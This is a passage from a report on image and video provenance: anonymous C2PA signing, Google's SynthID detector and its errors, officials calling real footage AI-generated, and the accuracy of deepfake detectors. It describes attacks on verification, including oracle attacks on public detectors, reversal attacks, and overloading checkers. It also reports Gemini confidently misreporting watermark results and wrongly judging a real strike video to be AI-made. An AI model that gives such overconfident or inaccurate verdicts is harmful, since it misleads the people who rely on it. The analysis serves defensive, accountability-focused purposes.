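| Unlinkable signatures | Sees only what she discloses, such as her employer | The same, even if it issued the credential | Knows who has credentials, but not who signed | A list of possible signers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Sees that a trusted CA certified the signer | The same if she makes the proof. Sees her certificate if the newsroom makes it | Can't tell which certificate she used | The signed original, if anyone kept it |

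Paquin describes a news organisation that wants proof that a picture came from one of its photographers, but doesn't want to be able to identify which one, in case a government forces it to tell. If a whistleblower signed with a credential from an employer who could recognise the signature, hiding the whistleblower's name from the public would be of little use.

These methods hide only the signer. A picture with a perfectly anonymous signature can still contain GPS coordinates or a face reflected in a window. Adding an anonymous identity assertion to an ordinary file also gives the signer little protection. Paquin explains in *C2PA Signer Privacy* that the camera's own signature covers the whole manifest and can still identify the signer.

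The size of the group also matters. If 200 photographers had AFP credentials but only three were in the city that day, police would have three suspects.

### Holding an anonymous signer to account

The more thoroughly a system hides the signer, the harder it is to respond when a signed picture turns out to be false. Paquin's methods can show that someone with a trusted certificate signed a file without showing who it was. Paul Reinitz, a consultant whom IPTC quotes, therefore goes too far about signatures when he argues that "you can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity". His claim is closer to the truth when the question is whether the event in the picture happened as shown. If the police say the photographer staged a beating with actors, someone needs to ask her where she was standing and whether she has the frames from before and after. An agency that can't identify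 her can't ask unless she comes forward.

The same protection would also shield a dishonest photographer. If one of the 200 used her credential to sign AI-generated pictures, AFP would know that one of its photographers had lied, but not which one. It might have to cancel everyone's credentials and issue new ones, much as Nikon revoked every certificate after one fault. With one-use certificates, the CA might be able to identify the culprit and stop issuing them to her, but a court could demand the same records to identify an honest photographer.

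Cryptographers have developed a compromise called a group signature, which hides the signer from everyone except a designated "opener". If AFP held that power, it could investigate a suspected fake, but a government could also order it to identify a source. AFP could split the power with a press council and a lawyer abroad, so that nobody could identify the signer unless all three agreed. A government would then find it harder to identify the signer, but AFP would also take longer to stop a forger.

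A simpler arrangement might be enough for the protest photograph. The photographer tells one editor who she is, the editor checks her account, and the newspaper signs the picture in its own name. Readers can then hold the newspaper responsible, and the editor can go back to the photographer with questions. But the police would question the editor first, so the photographer's safety would depend on whether the country's courts protect journalists' sources.

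## Who runs the watermark checks, and what happens when they are wrong?

If a platform strips the newspaper's signature from the protest photograph, a watermark check may be the only provenance test left. Watermarks survive copying better than manifests do, but the company that adds a watermark usually also controls the software that finds it. In October 2026 Google let the public use the detector for SynthID, the best-known watermarking system. Within two weeks, a British fact-checking charity had found five apparently real pictures that the detector flagged as AI-made or AI-edited.

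### How SynthID marks an image

Google introduced SynthID in 2023. According to Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, its image version adds a watermark after an AI model has generated the picture. A separate program that Google trained, called an encoder, makes tiny changes to the pixels that the detector later looks for. These changes normally survive screenshots, resizing and compression.

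Nemecek and colleagues tested a different watermark, Meta's Pixel Seal, which hides a 256-bit message in each image. The detector reads 256 bits back and counts how many match the expected message. Unmarked images matched on about 50% of the bits, as random guesses would, and marked images on 99.9%. The researchers counted a watermark as present above 75%, or 192 bits, a threshold that can turn a faint signal into a yes or no. If the bits from an unmarked image were independent coin tosses, fewer than one image in 100 trillion would reach that score.

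The detector's operator chooses the detection threshold. A lower threshold finds more damaged watermarks but also flags more unwatermarked pictures. The operator also decides which companies' watermarks to look for, how to word the result and whether to keep the service running.

This gives the operator more power over the verdict than any single C2PA validator has. A reader who doubts one validator can try another, because the key that checks a signature is public. People who upload a file to Google's detector get an answer but can't inspect the calculation behind it.

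### From a waiting list to a public website

Google offered an early version of the detector to journalists, media professionals and researchers in May 2025. At the end of that year it added a check to its Gemini chatbot, and Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reported over 20 billion watermarked items. By October 2026 Google had watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos.

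OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026 and runs its own verification page, which also checks for C2PA data. At first, Gemini still recognised only content from Google's tools, so in July a fact-checker had to use OpenAI's page to check a suspected ChatGPT image.

In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Google DeepMind's Kohli (2026) announced that the public website opened on 7 October. The site checks images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google promised support for Apple "soon". The site is free, but users have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account.

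Many generators remain outside the system. Meta has its own checker, which missed some of Meta's AI images after Reuters cropped them. Elon Musk's Grok isn't covered either. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) uploaded a Grok image to Google's site, which found no watermark. It displayed a note that the image might have come from a company outside the partnership, or from a partner before it adopted SynthID. This was accurate, but Novak expects many people to take a missing watermark to mean that a picture is real.

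### The McConnell image

In early July 2026, a picture spread on Reddit and X that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. It was believable because McConnell had gone to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had rarely appeared in public since. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the image and debunked it by 8 July, according to Сизов (2026), in *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла*. The watermark survived even though people had taken screenshots of the picture on several platforms, which would have removed any manifest.

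The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* described the evidence as entirely fabricated. The watermark alone could not prove this, because a real hospital photograph retouched with Google's AI could have given the same result. But it did give Snopes strong evidence against the rumour within days, when McConnell's absence made it hard to disprove by other means.

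SynthID has since helped identify fakes made with another company's tools. In September, Full Fact used it to trace a fake picture of Britain's home secretary to OpenAI (*AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online*, 2026). A shared watermark is useful because fact-checkers rarely know in advance which company's tool made a picture.

### Should anyone be able to run the detector?

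Young and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to hidden watermarks. A private watermark is open only to a small group, such as a company's employees. A restricted one is also open to selected outsiders, such as journalists and platforms. A public one lets anyone use the detector or the underlying code.

Opening a detector to the public creates a security risk. Each answer gives an attacker a little information about how to defeat the watermark, and with unlimited checks the attacker can learn a lot. Security researchers call this an "oracle attack". Digital signatures largely avoid the problem, because the public key that verifies a signature doesn't help anyone produce one. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards before opening a detector, such as several watermarks in each file or different keys for different uses.

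Restricting access to a detector makes its results hard to challenge. Suppose only approved organisations could use SynthID's detector, and the interior ministry announced it had found a watermark in the protest photograph. If the newspaper had no access, it would have to find an approved organisation willing to repeat the test. The public site lets it run the same check in a minute and publish the result. Public access therefore makes it much harder to lie about what the detector found. It offers less protection when the detector is wrong, because everyone who uses it may get the same wrong answer.

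Google's sign-in requirement could help the company limit suspicious use, but may also let it connect a check to a person.

The Microsoft team instead recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, which it defines as those based on a valid C2PA manifest, including one recovered through a watermark. Investigators could also see the weaker signals. Snopes could then still have examined the McConnell image, but an ordinary reader would not have seen a result based on the watermark alone. Somebody would have to decide who counts as an investigator, and a government could try to influence that decision, much as it might try to influence a register of publishers.

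### Errors outside the watermark

A user can receive the wrong answer even when a watermark is intact and the detector reads it correctly. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes such a fault. In July 2026, staff at Lead Stories, the fact-checking site Schenk co-founded, noticed that Gemini was giving contradictory answers about whether one video had a SynthID watermark.

To test Gemini's watermark check, Schenk generated a picture of a robot with Gemini, took a real photograph of a person, and made a short video of each. He opened four chats and uploaded a real file and an AI-generated one to each, varying the order. Each time he asked about the second file, Gemini repeated its result for the first. A real photograph uploaded after an AI image therefore appeared to have a watermark, and an AI image uploaded after a real one appeared to have none. His colleagues got the same results with other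 files.

On 16 July, Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this. Schenk suspected that the chatbot had mixed up the results between calling the detector and answering the user. Google had said that Gemini would combine the watermark check with "its own reasoning", so users could not easily tell which part of an answer came from the detector.

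In January, The Intercept (2026) got conflicting answers from Gemini about an image that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first answered that the image contained signs of manipulation with Google's AI, but in the reporters' third test it answered that Google's AI had not made the image. The Intercept wrote that these answers raised "serious questions" about SynthID's reliability.

The public website does not use the chatbot, which removes one source of error. But Google's checks in Search, Gemini and the Chrome browser handle more than a million requests a day, so even rare mistakes add up. As an illustration, if one answer in 10,000 were wrong, people would receive about 100 wrong answers a day.

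### Five politicians' pictures

On 21 October, Full Fact (2026) published its investigation of the detector, which had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" by AI. The people who posted them denied this, and Full Fact called the images "apparently real". Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The denials don't prove that the detector was wrong. A politician might not know that an assistant had removed a lamp post with a phone app, and some would have a reason to lie. The detector might also have found a signal that wasn't there, or its software might have returned the wrong result, as Gemini's did in July. Someone could also have added a watermark to a real picture on purpose, though this seems less likely for five images. The original camera files and a record of the edits would help distinguish these possibilities.

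Google's decision to update the tool suggests that Google was responsible for at least part of the problem. It doesn't prove that there was a false detection, because the update may only have changed how the tool words its results. Five cases also cannot show how often the detector makes mistakes.

They do show how hard it is to contest a result. The politicians could deny using AI, but they had no independent way to test the file for SynthID. A fact-checking charity took up the question and Google acted, probably partly because the politicians were prominent. A freelance photographer whose picture embarrassed the police might wait much longer for help, and most of the argument about the picture could be over by then.

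### Light editing and fabrication

Google told Full Fact that its SynthID watermark can't reveal whether AI generated a whole image or modified an existing one, according to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*. Digital Camera World's *Google Photos now watermarks all AI-generated content using SynthID* reports that Google Photos adds the watermark to pictures that people edit with AI tools such as Magic Editor. A family photograph with a litter bin removed can therefore carry the same kind of mark as an invented picture of a senator in hospital.

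Chatbots can make the ambiguity worse. Novak uploaded a wholly AI-generated picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's mascot Grimace to Gemini. Gemini correctly reported AI involvement but described the picture as a real photograph from March 2024 with Grimace added. Novak could not find any such photograph.

Even a small edit can cause confusion about a picture. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* examined a picture that John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party (SNP), had shared from a press event in Edinburgh. Other photographs of the event showed a darker billboard and legible signs, but the writing on the signs in Swinney's version was garbled. The party said it had quickly edited the picture to improve a billboard obscured by sunlight, and that the people were "100% real". It didn't say whether it had used AI.

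The SNP's picture showed a real event, but some of its details were wrong. If the newspaper's photo editor sharpened the protest photograph with an AI tool, the tool might leave the officer's baton where it was but invent digits on his badge. The police could then truthfully say that AI had altered the evidence, even though the newspaper was right that the beating happened.

Platforms have struggled for years to reflect this distinction in their labels. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes how Meta replaced "Made with AI" with "AI info" after the original label appeared on pictures with minor modifications. The new wording is less likely to be false but gives viewers less information.

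Young and colleagues suggest that verification sites show where a picture was edited and, when possible, include thumbnails of the original material. They also want platforms to let users download the full manifest. These details would help readers see that an AI tool had changed the sky and not the officer, though the thumbnails would carry the privacy risk described earlier. The need for such detail will probably grow, because the team expects most media to mix real and synthetic material. A label that reports only whether someone used AI would then apply to most pictures but rarely be useful.

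### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

A file can carry both a C2PA manifest and a watermark, and software usually checks them separately. Nemecek and colleagues studied what happens when the two conflict for the same picture.

In one experiment, researchers generated 500 images with AI and added Pixel Seal watermarks. They then made two signed versions of each image. One version's manifest disclosed that AI had created the image, while the other's recorded only an edit in a photo program and didn't mention AI. Both signatures passed verification for all 500 images. The watermark detector correctly identified both versions as AI-generated.

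The researchers then submitted one of the images to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify website, which did not check the watermark. With the honest manifest, the site reported that AI had generated the image. With the misleading one, it presented the image as human-edited and didn't mention AI. It did display a warning about an unrecognised certificate issuer, because the team had made its own certificate for the experiment.

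Their remedy is to compare the two results. If a valid manifest doesn't disclose AI but a detector finds an AI watermark, the software reports a contradiction. This rule correctly classified all 3,500 of their test files, including pictures they had compressed, cropped or passed through a simulated screenshot.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection, and they tested only one unusually robust watermark, which was not SynthID. Once the watermark survived, correct classification was almost automatic. The researchers acknowledge that a weaker watermark could disappear and leave only the misleading manifest, and their check would then find nothing wrong.

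All the test pictures were AI-generated, so the experiment didn't measure how the rule would treat real photographs. Yet the researchers call any file with this contradiction an "authenticated fake". Suppose the photographer removes a speck of dust with an AI tool that adds a watermark, and the newspaper's software then signs the picture without recording that step. The rule would correctly find a contradiction, but "fake" would be the wrong word for the picture. It would be fairer to tell viewers that the two records disagree and that someone needs to examine the editing history.

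Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA could require programs to check for an existing watermark before they sign a file. That would catch many contradictions at the time of signing. But it would also make signing depend on access to detectors, and a company that runs one, such as Google, could then affect which pictures other companies' software would sign. C2PA would need rules for what happens when a detector is unavailable or its result is disputed.

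### Making real media look synthetic

Mistakes, careless edits and deliberate attacks can all make a real photograph look artificial. Young and colleagues call an attack a "reversal" attack when it makes authentic material appear synthetic or synthetic material appear authentic. One of their examples is the trivial AI edit to a picture of police violence, described earlier.

Another kind of attack targets the service that people use to check a file. Someone could overload it just before releasing false material, so nobody could get an answer while the story was spreading. The team doesn't expect technology to stop advanced attackers, such as states, which it thinks will be able to undermine even the best current manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

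This is a reason to combine the methods and to be modest about the results. The study recommends that AI companies link manifests to watermarks. It also asks C2PA to develop consistent ways of displaying results, based on research into how people understand them, and calls for regular tests in which specialists try to mislead both the software and its users. These measures would make many attacks harder, but they would not help much with an unsigned phone video, which has no manifest to recover.

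### What could a government demand from the operator?

California's law and the EU's code already require some AI companies to let outsiders use their detectors. A government that wanted to influence the argument over the protest photograph might ask for something else. The possibilities below are inferences from how such services work.

A state could demand records of who used the checker. Server logs may show only which internet address checked a banned video, but Google's public site requires an account, so its records might identify the person if Google kept them. A court might also be able to find out who generated a satirical image of a minister if the watermark carried an identifier that the company had linked to a customer's account.

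Officials could also ask the operator to change a result. Google could presumably make its website return "not detected" for a ministry's AI-generated picture without touching the watermark, or "detected" for a real one. Outsiders would have trouble proving it. Schenk exposed Gemini's fault with a few files whose origin he knew, and anyone could repeat that kind of test, but it would reveal only general faults and miss a result changed for a single picture. OpenAI's separate page offers a check only where both companies' detectors can read the same watermark.

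A government could more quietly make the service unavailable by ordering Google to block the detector in its country during an election, or by blocking the website itself. It could also ask an AI company for a private version of an image generator that adds no watermark, so the public detector would find nothing in its images.

The American government has the most direct legal power over Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Apple because they are American companies, and South Korea has similar power over Kakao. Other governments can threaten to fine these companies or restrict their access to local markets. Such threats may be enough to get a service blocked locally but are less likely to change its results worldwide.

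Neither Schenk's account of the July fault nor Novak's of the public launch describes a government demanding user records, a changed result or a shutdown. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a court can forbid a company from disclosing an order for records, and the public detector is only two months old. Some of the known failures have ordinary explanations and others remain unexplained, but none shows signs of government involvement. If an operator changed a result under pressure, though, the person who uploaded the picture would see the same short message that an honest mistake produces.

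## How do officials dismiss real footage as AI-generated?

An official who wants people to doubt a video can say that AI made it and leave others to prove him wrong, without having to change a detector's result. Officials in Venezuela, the United States and France have done this since 2025, with very different evidence.

### The Venezuelan boat video

On 2 September 2025, President Trump announced that US forces had attacked a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people, whom he called members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He posted a video of the boat exploding. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, replied on X that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had given Trump an AI video as "proof". Ñáñez called his claim "thus proven" based on an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot, according to Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump’s Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers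 Is AI*.

Gemini had rated the video "highly likely" to be AI-generated, although it could not identify the tools used. It described the explosion as resembling a simplified cartoon and the water as unnatural. It also listed the word "UNCLASSIFIED" and an unidentified watermark as typical of AI content. Interior minister Diosdado Cabello also told state television that the footage appeared to be AI-generated.

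Reporters found evidence of the attack that did not depend on the video. Journalists from El Pitazo, an independent Venezuelan outlet, spoke to relatives and neighbours in the coastal town of San Juan de Unare and confirmed that 11 men had died, eight of them from the town, Guardian Media reported. Families posted the men's names and photographs online. Several fishermen and a local leader also told the Associated Press (AP) that the boat had left from the town, in a report carried by Courthouse News. The following week, Cabello himself complained that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people", according to Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*.

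In a preliminary check with manipulation-detection tools, Reuters found no clear evidence that the video had been altered, according to a press report archived on the website of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The relatives' accounts are stronger evidence that the attack happened. They make it very hard to believe that the United States invented the strike, though they don't show that every frame is unaltered or that the men belonged to a gang.

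Venezuelan ministers also worked against their country's interests by calling the video AI-generated, because it was the best public evidence that American forces had killed people at sea.

### Why a chatbot's opinion is not a watermark check

A watermark check tests for one specific signal, so researchers can measure how often it makes mistakes. A chatbot asked whether a video looks real instead produces a plausible assessment of what it sees, and its answer may change with the wording of the question.

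Gemini's reasons were weak. Distance and compression can make a real explosion look like a cartoon. The American military often marks the footage it releases "UNCLASSIFIED", so the label fits a real military video at least as well as a fake one. Another reason, that AI videos were becoming more common, was true but irrelevant to this video.

The answer could not have come from a SynthID check, because Google did not add one to Gemini until the end of 2025. Fact-checkers then began using Gemini specifically to check for Google's watermark. In January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a picture spread of soldiers, one with "DEA" on his uniform. PolitiFact gave Gemini an uncropped copy, and it found the watermark. An X user had also said that he made the picture with AI. Gemini could still misreport a watermark result, as Schenk later showed, but other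 people could at least repeat the test.

Asking a second chatbot would not have helped Ñáñez much. When X users asked Grok about the boat video, its answer also cited a stylised explosion and unnatural water, but added that it was uncertain. When two chatbots respond to the same blurry features, their agreement can look like independent confirmation, but they are probably making the same mistake.

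Even a dedicated AI detector might not have settled the question, because a real video can test positive if someone has put it through an AI tool. The cybersecurity expert Daren Dhoray told Guardian Media that without the original file, nobody could give a definitive answer from the technology alone.

### Trump and the White House window

On the day he announced the boat strike, Trump dismissed a different video as AI-generated. It appeared to show someone throwing a small black bag and a long white object out of an upstairs White House window. A White House official had told reporters that a contractor was doing routine maintenance while Trump was away. Hours later, a Fox News reporter showed Trump the clip in the Oval Office. "No, that's probably AI-generated," he replied, according to Fox News. He said the windows were bulletproof and sealed, and weighed about 600 pounds each.

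Trump's argument was that nobody could open the window. If that were true, the video would have to be fake, and someone could have checked by trying the window. He didn't identify any flaw in the footage, and there is no public evidence that AI made it. His staff had treated the video as real, and their explanation implied that somebody had opened the window.

Trump called an apparently real video of a bag being thrown out AI-generated. Moments later, he suggested that he might blame AI if "something happens really bad", which was more revealing because little depended on who had thrown out the bag. Smith (2025) pointed out the irony of the two comments in *Trump says the video of garbage bags*.

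### Macron's two claims about AI

French President Emmanuel Macron's office had made a similar mistake in May 2025. An AP video showed Brigitte Macron pushing her husband's face as they prepared to leave their plane in Vietnam. RTÉ's *In the age of AI, is doubt becoming a political strategy?* reports that a senior adviser suggested to reporters, before anyone had verified the video, that AI might have made it. The office acknowledged that the video was genuine only after AP published the full recording.

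The adviser offered no evidence but may not have been lying. Weeks earlier, a false story had spread that Macron had handled a bag of cocaine at a diplomatic meeting, so his staff had reason to expect another fake. Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, told RTÉ that she didn't know whether they were covering something up or just found the scene hard to believe.

Macron's statement in October 2026 is harder to judge. Protests over living costs had led to rioting and looting in Paris and other cities, and Trump had blamed Muslim migrants without evidence. On 21 October, Macron told reporters in Qatar that AI-generated images had shown "scenes that never actually happened in France". He did not identify the images or explain how he knew they were false, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026).

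He was right that fakes were circulating. One set showed a protester in a Pink Panther costume. Full Fact's *Viral imagery of Pink Panther protester in France is AI-generated* (2026) reported that the images and videos contained a SynthID watermark, garbled text and material from old protest photographs. Another picture supposedly showed an elderly couple in Paris after rioters had robbed them and left them half-naked. Maldita.es' *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos* (2026) found that it was AI-generated, and pointed out two heads without bodies and a hand with four fingers. Loupia (2026), in *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées... l’IA s’invite*, reported that French politicians and a police union had shared AI images of the protests without checking them. Some of the misleading material was not made with AI, such as the footage from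 Albania that Zaki (2026) describes in *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France*.

The riots were real, and Macron didn't deny them. Unlike Ñáñez, he didn't call any particular genuine video fake. But because he didn't say which images he meant, his supporters could apply his remark to any recording they disliked. Someone who had filmed a real fire couldn't rebut an accusation that might not have been about their video.

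Macron could easily have named the picture of the elderly couple and explained what was wrong with it, since Maldita.es had published its findings two days before he spoke. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that an official who makes such a claim should name the clip, give a verification method that others can repeat, and issue a correction if the claim is wrong.

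### How accurate are AI detectors on real-world footage?

A government could make its claim look more scientific by running the footage through a commercial AI detector. Independent tests suggest that the results would often be wrong, especially for video.

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos that had circulated on social media since 2018, mostly in the United States. Journalists or fact-checkers had already investigated all of them. The best commercial image detector, Reality Defender, classified 93.5% correctly.

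The videos were harder. Fakes made up 141 of the 173, so a program that called every video fake would have been right 82% of the time. No commercial tool or chatbot beat that score. The table gives results for two commercial tools and three chatbots, with error counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | Accuracy | Fakes missed, out of 141 | Real videos called fake, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
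| AI or Not | 75% | 24 | 19 |
| Hive | 45% | 93 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 52 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 35 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 39 | 6 |
| Calling everything fake | 82% | 0 | 32 |

Overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake a tool tends to make. AI or Not was more accurate than Hive, but it called more than half of the real videos fake. Hive rarely called real videos fake, but it missed about two-thirds of the fakes. (Lin and colleagues' commentary describes Hive's errors the other way round, which doesn't fit their own figures.) Hive would therefore be safer for a bystander whose genuine video embarrasses the police, while AI or Not would be better for exposing a forgery. These error rates are rough because the test included only 32 real videos.

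A third commercial tool, Incode, specialises in faces and rejects files without a large enough face. It could not have assessed the boat video, and it might reject many crowd scenes.

The study also included three detectors from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One of them missed more than 99% of the fake images and every fake video. Lin and colleagues suggest that these detectors were trained on output from a narrow range of AI generators and may not have been updated after the programme ended.

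*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test on 45 hours of video and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of the videos and 82% of the images. The image detector was correct for 99% of the images it labelled fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

Free, open-source detectors did much worse in tests by Chandra and colleagues than on the laboratory data their developers had used. The tests measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. One video detector's AUC fell from 0.96 on its original test data to 0.63. The team estimated that human analysts could reach at least 90% accuracy, partly because they could trace a file's source as well as examine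 the file.

Detectors have improved since these tests, but so have AI generators. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviewed the research and found that detectors still struggled outside the laboratory. In one test, leading detectors did little better than guessing on a set of AI images that had fooled people. In another, lowering a file's quality defeated most open-source tools. In July 2026, Hany Farid, a professor who specialises in detecting deepfakes, said that deepfakes were evading tools he had built, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

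### Why most flagged clips can be real

When fakes are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more real videos than fake ones, as in the earlier example of 1,000 protest photographs.

The general formula is:

share of flagged clips that are real = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

Suppose that AI made 50 of 1,000 clips of a demonstration, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real clips. It will flag 45 fakes and 95 real clips, so about 68% of the flagged clips will be real.

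The result depends heavily on p. If half of the 1,000 clips were synthetic, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and 50 real clips, so only 10% of the flagged clips would be real. A detector can therefore be useful to a fact-checker who examines only suspicious videos, yet do a lot of damage on a platform that scans every upload, as China's and India's labelling rules encourage.

The error rates in the example are realistic for images. In Lin and colleagues' test, Reality Defender caught about 94% of the fake images and wrongly flagged 4 of the 32 real ones. Judging by the table, some tools would do considerably worse on video.

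An official can also improve his odds of getting a real clip flagged as AI-generated by trying several detectors. If each one wrongly flags 10% of real clips and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five will flag a particular real clip is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The actual chance would probably be lower, because detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. But the official could publish only a result that flags the clip, and nobody would know how many detectors he had tried.

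### Who sells detectors to governments?

Governments pay for some detection technology. In December 2024, the US Department of Defense gave Hive a two-year, $2.4 million contract to help detect AI-generated images, video and audio. DARPA's programme funded detectors directly. Police forces and election authorities are also likely customers, though they don't always announce which tools they use.

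Outsiders can test some detection products, but they may not be able to publish everything they learn. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models from seven suppliers: Hive, Reality Defender, Pindrop, AI or Not, Hiya, Sensity AI and the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Their contracts required them to hide which supplier got which score, so readers can learn that the best video model was right 78% of the time, but not who made it. The cost of each check also prevented the team from running every model on the full collection.

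Lin and colleagues named the tools they tested. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98% or 99%, but four of the image tools scored below 65%, which shows why independent testing is useful.

A newspaper that tested the public version of a detector might not learn much about a ministry's version. The ministry could have bought a customised model or lowered the score at which the software labels a clip fake. If the interior minister announced that a detector had identified a protest photograph as AI-generated, nobody could tell whether the result was genuine or invented without the exact file and the version and threshold he had used. The exact file matters because a compressed copy from social media could get a different score from the original.

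### Does calling a video fake actually work?

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article on deepfakes. A false denial may succeed without persuading everyone if it creates doubt until public attention moves on. Chesney and Citron expected the problem to grow as the public learned about deepfakes, because a false denial works only on people who know such fakes are possible.

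The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians from either written reports or video. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. Some of these responses stressed that people can no longer know what is true, while others tried to rally supporters by accusing the politician's opponents of spreading lies.

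Both types of denial increased support for politicians across party lines when the scandal appeared in writing. They worked better than staying silent or apologising, but were largely ineffective against video. They didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

These results support Chesney and Citron's argument when the evidence is a written report, but not when it is a video, where deepfakes should have made denial easiest. Participants may have trusted what they saw. But the study came out in 2024, before today's video generators, when people had less reason to suspect that a realistic video was fake, so repeating the experiment now might give a different result. The study also measured support for a politician after a single denial, not the effect of a government repeating the claim for weeks on state television.

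John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow published another pair of experiments in 2022, in which warnings about deepfakes made participants more likely to think that real political videos were fake, without making them better at spotting actual fakes. This fits Chesney and Citron's concern about public awareness. It also suggests that even an accurate statement like Macron's could increase distrust of genuine riot footage, particularly since he gave viewers no help in telling real footage from fake.

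The Venezuelan and French cases show that a denial can fail when independent evidence exists. In the French case, AP had the full recording from Vietnam, and in the Venezuelan case, the dead men's families could give their own accounts. The photographer at the demonstration might have neither a longer recording nor witnesses willing to be named.

### The Iowa Supreme Court's ruling

Courts can require evidence for a claim that AI made a video. On 9 October 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Amyda* that merely suggesting a video was a deepfake was not enough to exclude it (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*).

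A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothes and body, along with a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the recording device and could not establish the video's digital history. The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. He added that the video was a copy and that modern AI could produce convincing fabrications.

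The court rejected both arguments. Iowa's rules allow circumstantial evidence of a video's authenticity, and the woman's detailed identification was enough. The rules also generally allow copies unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. The defendant's lawyer had cited well-known deepfakes but presented no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged the growing danger of AI fabrications but considered the lawyer's argument speculative.

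The ruling decided only that the jury could see the video, so a defendant can still try to persuade jurors that a recording is fake. A fair objection to the court's approach is that a defendant may have no way to find evidence of manipulation if the original file and device are missing. Someone with photographs of the bedroom and the tattoo could also put both into a fabricated video. But the opposite rule would be worse, because anyone could exclude a genuine video by mentioning that deepfakes exist.

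The officials' claims would have been hard to sustain under the Iowa standard. Macron's remark, like the defence lawyer's argument, established that fakes existed but did not connect them to a particular recording. Ñáñez challenged a specific video but cited only Gemini's assessment as evidence. Popular AI's proposal would hold officials to a similar standard outside court, although nobody can enforce it at a press conference.

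The court didn't require a signature, a watermark or any record of where the video came from. An unsigned photograph of police striking a demonstrator could therefore also be admissible in Iowa if a witness recognised the street and the officers. The photographer could testify herself, but she would have to give up her anonymity.

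## What does a signature prove when the signer is a government?

Governments have pressured the people who sign and check media, and some have begun to sign media themselves. A valid signature can show that a video came from a ministry, but viewers still have to decide whether to believe the ministry. Signed official videos could also make people trust unsigned footage from witnesses less.

### The UK government's trial

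On 6 October 2026, the British government announced that it would test Content Credentials over the following weeks on "some of our digital content". Government Communications (2026), part of the Cabinet Office, explained that AI-generated content was becoming harder to spot and that people needed to trust information from official channels. It didn't specify which departments or types of content the trial covered.

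The credentials show who created the content, where they produced it, and which tools and edits they used. A viewer can see this by putting the file into a free checker such as Adobe's Inspect tool, but most people probably won't. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) notes that users don't see credentials by default. A browser extension shows a small "cr" symbol, and LinkedIn displays the same symbol on images with valid credentials. But LinkedIn strips the data from the copy it displays, so a reader who saves that copy can't check its credentials elsewhere.

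The government also slightly overstated what the technology can do. It told viewers they could verify that content "has not been changed in a misleading way", but IPTC points out that a validator can't tell a malicious change from an innocent one.

### Ukraine's public broadcaster

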